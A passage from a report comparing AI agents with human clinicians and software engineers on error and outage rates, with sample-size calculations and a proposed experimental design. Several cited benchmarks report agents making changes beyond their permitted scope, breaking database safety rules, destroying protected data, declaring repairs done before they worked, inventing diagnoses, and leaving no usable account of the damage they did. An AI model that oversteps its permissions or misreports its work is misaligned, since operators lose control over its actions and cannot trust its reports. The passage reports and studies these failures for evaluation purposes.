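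The study was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If preventing 13% of treatment errors also prevented 13% of treatment failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. Researchers would need about 43,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The result is a good reason not to assume that better decisions help patients, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

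Severe harm is rarer still. Suppose it followed 1 in 1,000 visits without the tool, and the tool doubled the rate. The trial would have had about 5 cases in one group and 10 in the other, too few to tell the groups apart reliably. As in the running example, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling takes about 68 cases across both groups, or roughly 23,000 patients in each. If severe harm followed 1 in 10,000 visits, the study would need ten times as many patients. Penda's clinics receive more than 1,000 visits a day, so they could enroll enough patients for the smaller study in about seven weeks. Finding the severe cases would be harder, because researchers would have to review charts or contact patients in both groups rather than wait for staff to report harm.

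Even then, the study would compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. To learn whether AI fails worse than clinicians, researchers would have to let it treat some patients without a clinician's approval, which would be hard to justify before they know its severe-error rate. A safer first step is to have the AI write a plan for each visit without anyone acting on it. Reviewers who don't know which plan is the AI's could then grade both plans against what later happened to the patient. Only the clinician's plan would have been carried out, so the reviewers would still have to judge what the AI's plan would have done.

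## Comparisons with engineers in software operations

A software company soon notices when its service goes down, whereas hospitals can miss severe harm unless someone searches patients' charts. The company also automatically records every change to its code. Linking outages to the changes that caused them should show how many severe failures people and agents each cause per change, but companies rarely link them well enough.

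### What software teams record

Many teams track five measures developed by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines them in terms of deployments, or releases of changed software to the live system.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes |
| Change lead time | Time from saving a change in the shared code to running it live |
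| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time needed to recover from such a deployment |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident |

None of these measures shows who wrote a change or how much harm it did. For example, a deployment that hides a button for ten minutes and one that takes a bank's website offline for a day each count as one failure.

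Teams usually record severity in a separate incident log. Many companies grade incidents from level 1, such as a complete outage, down to level 4 or 5, but each company defines its own levels. After the worst incidents, engineers write a review, as GitLab's did in 2017. These reviews explain causes well, but many companies leave out individuals' names so that staff will speak openly.

To calculate severe failures per change, a company has to trace each severe incident to a change and then to the change's author. Many incidents don't start with a change to the code. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of high-severity incidents. The other causes included infrastructure, networks and failures in services that the software relied on. Even when a change did cause the incident, the deployment may combine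 work by several engineers and agents.

Google has solved part of the authorship problem by recording whether a person or an AI tool produced each piece of code as it was written. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used these records to study 3.52 million changes made in one year. By April 2026, AI had produced nearly 70% of new code whose origin was known. The study measured reliability by failed builds, errors found by automated checks, and changes that were later undone. These events are much more common than severe outages, and most do no harm to customers.

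Engineers who work without AI are becoming hard to find. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, has stopped comparing AI users with non-users because more than 90% of engineers now use AI and there is no control group left. *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, a 2026 report by DX's Reock on more than 500 organisations, gives 4% as the industry benchmark for failed changes.

### Safer builders, risky maintainers

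Researchers have therefore mostly compared people and agents on faults in the code itself. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for breaking changes, which alter a part of a program that other software may rely on. For example, if a developer renames a function, any program that uses the old name will stop working.

The data came from pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before accepting them) in popular Python projects. The researchers split them into patches, each covering one commit's changes to one file, and ran a program that checks for 17 patterns of breaking change. It flagged 805 of 23,333 agent patches (3.45%) and 2,733 of 36,991 human patches (7.40%).

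| Task | Agents | People | Agents ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% | 0.4 |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% | 0.5 |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% | 4.6 |
| Restructuring existing code | 6.72% | 4.36% | 1.5 |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% | 1.9 |

Ferdous and colleagues group the top three rows as building and the bottom two as maintenance. Agents broke less than people when adding features or fixing bugs, and more when restructuring code or doing chores. Performance work doesn't fit the paper's title, because it counts as building but agents did much worse than people at it.

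The overall result depends on the mix of tasks. People's overall rate is so close to their rate for new features that at least 85% of their patches must have been for features, the task on which they did worst. If agents and people had each divided their work equally among the five kinds of task, the agents' rate would have been 5.2% and the people's 4.7%, reversing the ranking.

The human sample is also effectively smaller than its patch count, because all 2,733 flagged human patches came from about 220 pull requests, or roughly 13 each. The agents' 805 flagged patches came from about 540. A few large human projects could therefore have a big effect on the 7.40% human rate. The program flagged 11.3% of agent pull requests and 21.2% of human ones, but the average human pull request had about 36 patches and the average agent one about 5, so people had many more chances to break something in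 each.

The researchers call these "potential" breaking changes. Two of the researchers checked 94 flagged patches and agreed with the program on about 95% of them, but this check doesn't measure how many breaks the program missed. A flagged change may be harmless because nobody uses the function, or deliberate because the maintainers are retiring an old feature.

### CodeRabbit's opposite result

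CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request when AI had helped write the code as when CodeRabbit presumed people had written it alone (10.83 across 320 pull requests, compared with 6.45 across 150). The report ends by recommending CodeRabbit's own AI review tool, so the company gains if readers conclude that AI-written code needs more checking.

The report defines an issue very broadly. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, and formatting problems 2.66 times as common. Such problems make code harder to maintain but rarely take a service down. Critical and major issues were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common, no more than the increase in issues overall. By these figures, an issue in AI-written code was no more likely to be severe than one in human code, contrary to the claim in one of the report's headings that severity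 escalates with AI.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the figure in a stronger form, stating that AI-generated code reportedly introduces 1.7 times as many "defects", a word few engineers would use for a formatting problem.

### How both results could be right

The two studies counted different things, so they don't contradict each other. An agent could rename fewer functions than people do and still write untidier code. Other studies show how much the ranking depends on the definition of a fault. *AIRA* (2026) looked for code that carries on after an error instead of reporting it, and found 0.435 serious cases per file in AI-written code and 0.242 in human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) counted warnings from a standard Python checker. Human code had more warnings than code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek's model, but fewer than code from Qwen.

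Differences in repositories and task difficulty can also bias the comparison. A project's maintainers may give agents small, well-described jobs and keep major redesigns for themselves, which would make agents look safer. CodeRabbit's data could make agents look less safe if AI-written pull requests were larger, because CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request rather than per line.

Authorship labels are unreliable too. CodeRabbit assumed that pull requests with no signs of AI use were written by humans, but says it can't guarantee this. Mislabelling AI-written pull requests as human makes the two groups look more alike than they are. If 30% of the supposedly human group had used AI and had as many issues as the AI group, the pull requests actually written by humans would average about 4.6 issues, and AI-written ones would have 2.4 times as many.

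In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in public projects. Most studies of adoption detect agents by searching for the agent's own account, but that method found only 3.3% of these commits. Khosravani and Mockus's data also covers almost entirely different agents from AIDev, the collection of pull requests that Ferdous and colleagues used. Agents that work in the cloud and submit pull requests appear to write mostly new features, while those that work on an engineer's own computer appear to do mostly maintenance. AIDev may therefore contain too little maintenance, the work on which agents broke the most.

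The result can also depend on whether researchers count faults before or after review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) covers only pull requests that projects had accepted. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain a change that later led to a bug, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the quarters studied. Stricter review of agents' work could produce this result even if agents made more mistakes to begin with.

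Neither Ferdous and colleagues nor CodeRabbit measured outages. Tests or reviewers may catch a breaking change before release, while a one-character mistake in a configuration file may stop a service without changing any function. To predict outages from either count, researchers would need to know, separately for people and agents, what share of the faults reach customers and do serious harm.

### Benchmarks of operations work

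Operations benchmarks are closer to the question because the agent has to investigate or repair a failing system. *SIR-Bench*, by Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services, tests whether an agent can tell real attacks from false alarms. The researchers built 794 cases by replaying attacks and harmless activity in cloud systems. Their agent detected 97.1% of the attacks, and they write that human analysts typically detect 85% to 90%.

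The agent missed 14 of the benchmark's 475 attacks, while a person would miss 48 to 71 at the human rate. But the human range comes from security teams' records, and no analyst worked on the benchmark's cases. The researchers also discarded draft cases with too little evidence, whereas real attackers may leave almost none. Analysts at work also face time pressure and incomplete information, so the comparison probably favours the agent in these respects. It may favour people in another respect, because a security team's records can include a missed attack only if someone discovers it later.

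Treating every alarm as an attack can also raise detection. The agent correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, within the human range of 70% to 80%. However, the paper's figures for the four kinds of attack average about 69%, slightly below that range.

*Incident-Arena*, by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), gives agents an hour to repair a fault in a working copy of a real or realistic application. A repair passes only if the service recovers under continued traffic, the fix survives a restart, and the agent stays within its permitted scope. The best set-up passed 64.3% of the time. In 448 of the 3,000 runs, the agent failed after changing a setting that the task did not allow it to change. In another 340, it completed the correct repair but declared the job finished before the service had recovered.

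No engineers attempted the 20 tasks, so nobody knows whether they would also have stopped too early. Clark et al. and Tian et al. likewise compare AI systems with one another. The best agent in *SREGym* fixed 78.5% of problems, while the best in *SRE-Marathon* scored 41.3 out of 100. *SRE-Marathon* injects about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and is deliberately harder than an ordinary hour of operations. An engineer might score badly too, so a low score doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

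Fu and colleagues describe ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 diagnosis tasks based on recorded data, 195 of which contain no fault. The weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Because ORCA-bench tests only diagnosis, it can't measure the damage an agent might do while attempting a repair. Fu and colleagues quote a human score for only one of the earlier benchmarks they review.

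*DBA-Bench*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), contains 106 fault scenarios in live copies of a PostgreSQL database. To pass, a participant has to repair the fault without breaking safety rules. Human database administrators passed 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system passed 17.9%. People therefore failed about 7 scenarios and the system failed about 87.

Many of those failures were faults left unrepaired, so not all of them would have done harm. Across all 848 automated runs, the systems repaired the fault in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of their successful repairs broke a safety rule. This is more worrying than the low pass rate. The human score may also reflect only one or two outstanding administrators.

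Chance can't explain a gap this large, but the gap may already be out of date. The two specialised database agents in the test ran on GPT-5.5, which is older than both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On *Incident-Arena*, the average pass rate rose from 37% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra.

The database company EDB (2026) also compared its agent with a skilled administrator. The agent resolved a slow query in 8 to 9 minutes, while the administrator took 60 to 85. The company chose one very common problem and measured speed, so the result provides no evidence about severe failures.

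### Surveys that blame AI for outages

Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders from March 2026. A quarter of respondents reported a complete outage caused directly by AI-generated code. Qodo, which commissioned the survey, sells AI code review. The published summary gives no comparable figure for code written by people, so it doesn't show which kind of code causes more outages.

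The share of companies with at least one outage also depends on how many changes they make. If 1 in 20,000 AI-written changes causes an outage, a company that makes 1,000 such changes has a 5% chance of at least one outage, and a company that makes 10,000 has a 39% chance. Qodo found that 40% of organisations with more than 10,000 employees had experienced an outage caused by AI-written changes, and suggests that these organisations have too few automated checks. But if their code were as safe as the average organisation's, making about 1.8 times as many AI-written changes would be enough to reach 40%. Organisations with 2,501 to 5,000 employees had more checks than average, and 27% of them still reported an outage.

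*AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) describes another survey, in which 78% of 200 technology managers saw more incidents once AI-generated code went live. New Relic, which ran the survey, sells software for monitoring live systems. This doesn't necessarily mean there were more incidents per change. In the DX data, the median number of pull requests per engineer rose 37% in a year, so incidents would also have risen 37% if the failure rate had stayed the same.

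Respondents also have to judge the cause themselves. An engineer who knows that AI wrote a faulty line may blame the AI, but wouldn't describe a colleague's mistake as an outage caused by human-written code. To get a usable comparison, a survey would have to ask how many outages and how many changes came from each source, and how the company decided who was responsible.

CodeRabbit similarly blames AI-generated code for a rising number of outages across the internet, and says the data overwhelmingly support this. But the increase it describes began in 2022, before most coding agents existed, and people in the discussion it cites also suggested layoffs and offshoring as causes. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports more careful research, which found that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often makes it less stable. This is a reason for concern about adopting AI, but the research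 describes whole organisations and doesn't separate agents' failures from people's.

### How to run a fair comparison

A large software company could settle much of this with an experiment. The company would write a list of planned changes and grade each one for risk before anyone knows who will do it. A computer would then randomly assign half the changes of each task type within each application to engineers and half to an agent. Grouping by task matters because Ferdous and colleagues found opposite results for features and maintenance.

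The company also has to decide whether the engineers it compares with the agent should use AI, since nearly all engineers do. Engineers with their usual tools, including AI, are the right comparison for deciding whether to let an agent work alone. Engineers without AI would show how people perform unaided, but some would be out of practice. Including both groups could answer both questions but would require a larger study.

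Each change must stay in its original group to the end. If the agent gives up on its 50 hardest changes and engineers finish them, moving those changes to the engineers' group will make the agent look safer because it abandoned the difficult work.

Engineers and agents need the same permissions, tests, reviewers and backups, because the set-up can greatly affect how often data is lost. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small AI models risky tasks on nine data systems with default settings. Protected data was permanently lost in 15% of the runs on MySQL and SQLite but in none of those on Apache Cassandra, which by default saves a copy before someone empties or deletes a table. More than half of all losses affected only a backup copy of one table. Loss rates varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%. If engineers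 worked on one system and the agent on another, the choice of system could decide the result.

Equal review is harder to arrange, because reviewers treat AI-written code differently. In Qodo's survey, 39% of developers said they scrutinise it more than a colleague's code. The company can hide the author's name and format all code with the same program. Reviewers may still recognise an agent's style, as the British doctors recognised GPT-4's summaries, so the company should ask reviewers to guess the author and should report how often they guess correctly.

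Before the study begins, the company should define a severe outage, for example as one that stops at least 10% of customers from using the service for 30 minutes, or that permanently destroys customer data. It should monitor every change for the same period, perhaps 90 days, because some faults appear only at the end of a month or under heavy traffic.

A comparison should also log near misses, such as dangerous changes caught in review, commands blocked by a permission limit, and releases withdrawn before they reached most customers. The log should start when the engineer or agent first submits the work, because earlier mistakes are visible only for agents. *Between the Commits* (2026) used an agent's records to count the bugs the agent fixed before saving its code, but found no comparable human figure because nobody records the mistakes developers correct as they type. The log should come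 from the systems themselves rather than from the engineer's or agent's own account. In at least 20% of the runs in which Kaya and colleagues' agents did damage, the agent left no usable account of it.

After each severe outage, two reviewers who don't know who made each change should independently decide which change caused the outage, using a timeline without names or messages. When several changes contributed, they should record all of them. Otherwise, they might blame whichever change came last.

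### How large the study would need to be

The sample size needed depends on how often changes cause severe outages, a rate that few companies publish. A plausible assumption is that 4% of engineers' changes fail, in line with the DX benchmark, and that 1 in 100 of those failures is severe. People would then cause one severe outage per 2,500 changes. The table shows how many changes would give an 80% chance of detecting a higher rate among agents.

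| Outcome | People | Agent | Changes needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failed change | 4% | 8% | 550 |
| Any failed change | 4% | 5% | 6,700 |
| Severe outage | 4 per 10,000 | 8 per 10,000 | 57,000 |
| Severe outage | 4 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 | 700,000 |

At the median rate in the DX data, an engineer completes about 100 pull requests a year, so 57,000 changes would take nearly 600 engineers a year. The two groups together would need 114,000 changes, about 3% of the number in the Google study. A company of Google's size could therefore detect a doubling of severe outages, but a typical company could not. If only 1 in 1,000 failures were severe, the study would need ten times as many changes.

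If the agent is as safe as people, it would take about 65,000 changes by the agent and 65,000 by people to rule out that the agent causes outages at twice the human rate. More changes would be needed if failures cluster within a service.

Smaller companies could pool their results if they agreed on definitions and assigned changes at random within each company. They could also start by counting failures of any severity, since 6,700 changes each from agents and engineers would be enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 4% and 5%. This would show whether agents cause more emergency repairs, but not whether they cause severe outages more often.

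### What randomisation cannot fix

Random assignment makes the two groups of changes similar, but it can't make them representative of all the company's work. Managers will probably refuse to let an agent change the payment system or move the main database, at least at first. If those changes cause most of the severe outages, the study will leave out the work that matters most.

Agents and engineers also affect each other's results because they work on the same software. An agent's change may pass every test but make the code harder to understand, so that an engineer breaks it a month later. The outage would then count against the engineers. Assigning each service entirely to agents or to engineers would reduce this problem but leave far fewer independent units to compare.

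Comparing equal numbers of changes from agents and engineers can hide problems caused by the volume of agent changes. In ordinary use, a company's agents might submit five times as many changes as its engineers do, and tired reviewers might then miss more faults from both. The company could test this by varying the number of agent changes that each review team receives.

Developers may also replace the agent several times during a year-long study. The company can keep one version throughout and end up with results for a product nobody uses anymore, or accept updates and get results averaged over several versions.

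An experiment on planned changes doesn't cover unplanned repairs, such as those that went wrong at GitLab and PocketOS. To compare people and agents on these repairs, a company would have to assign each new incident at random to an engineer or an agent. Few managers would agree to that during a real outage, so most of the evidence will have to come from staged faults that both engineers and agents try to repair.
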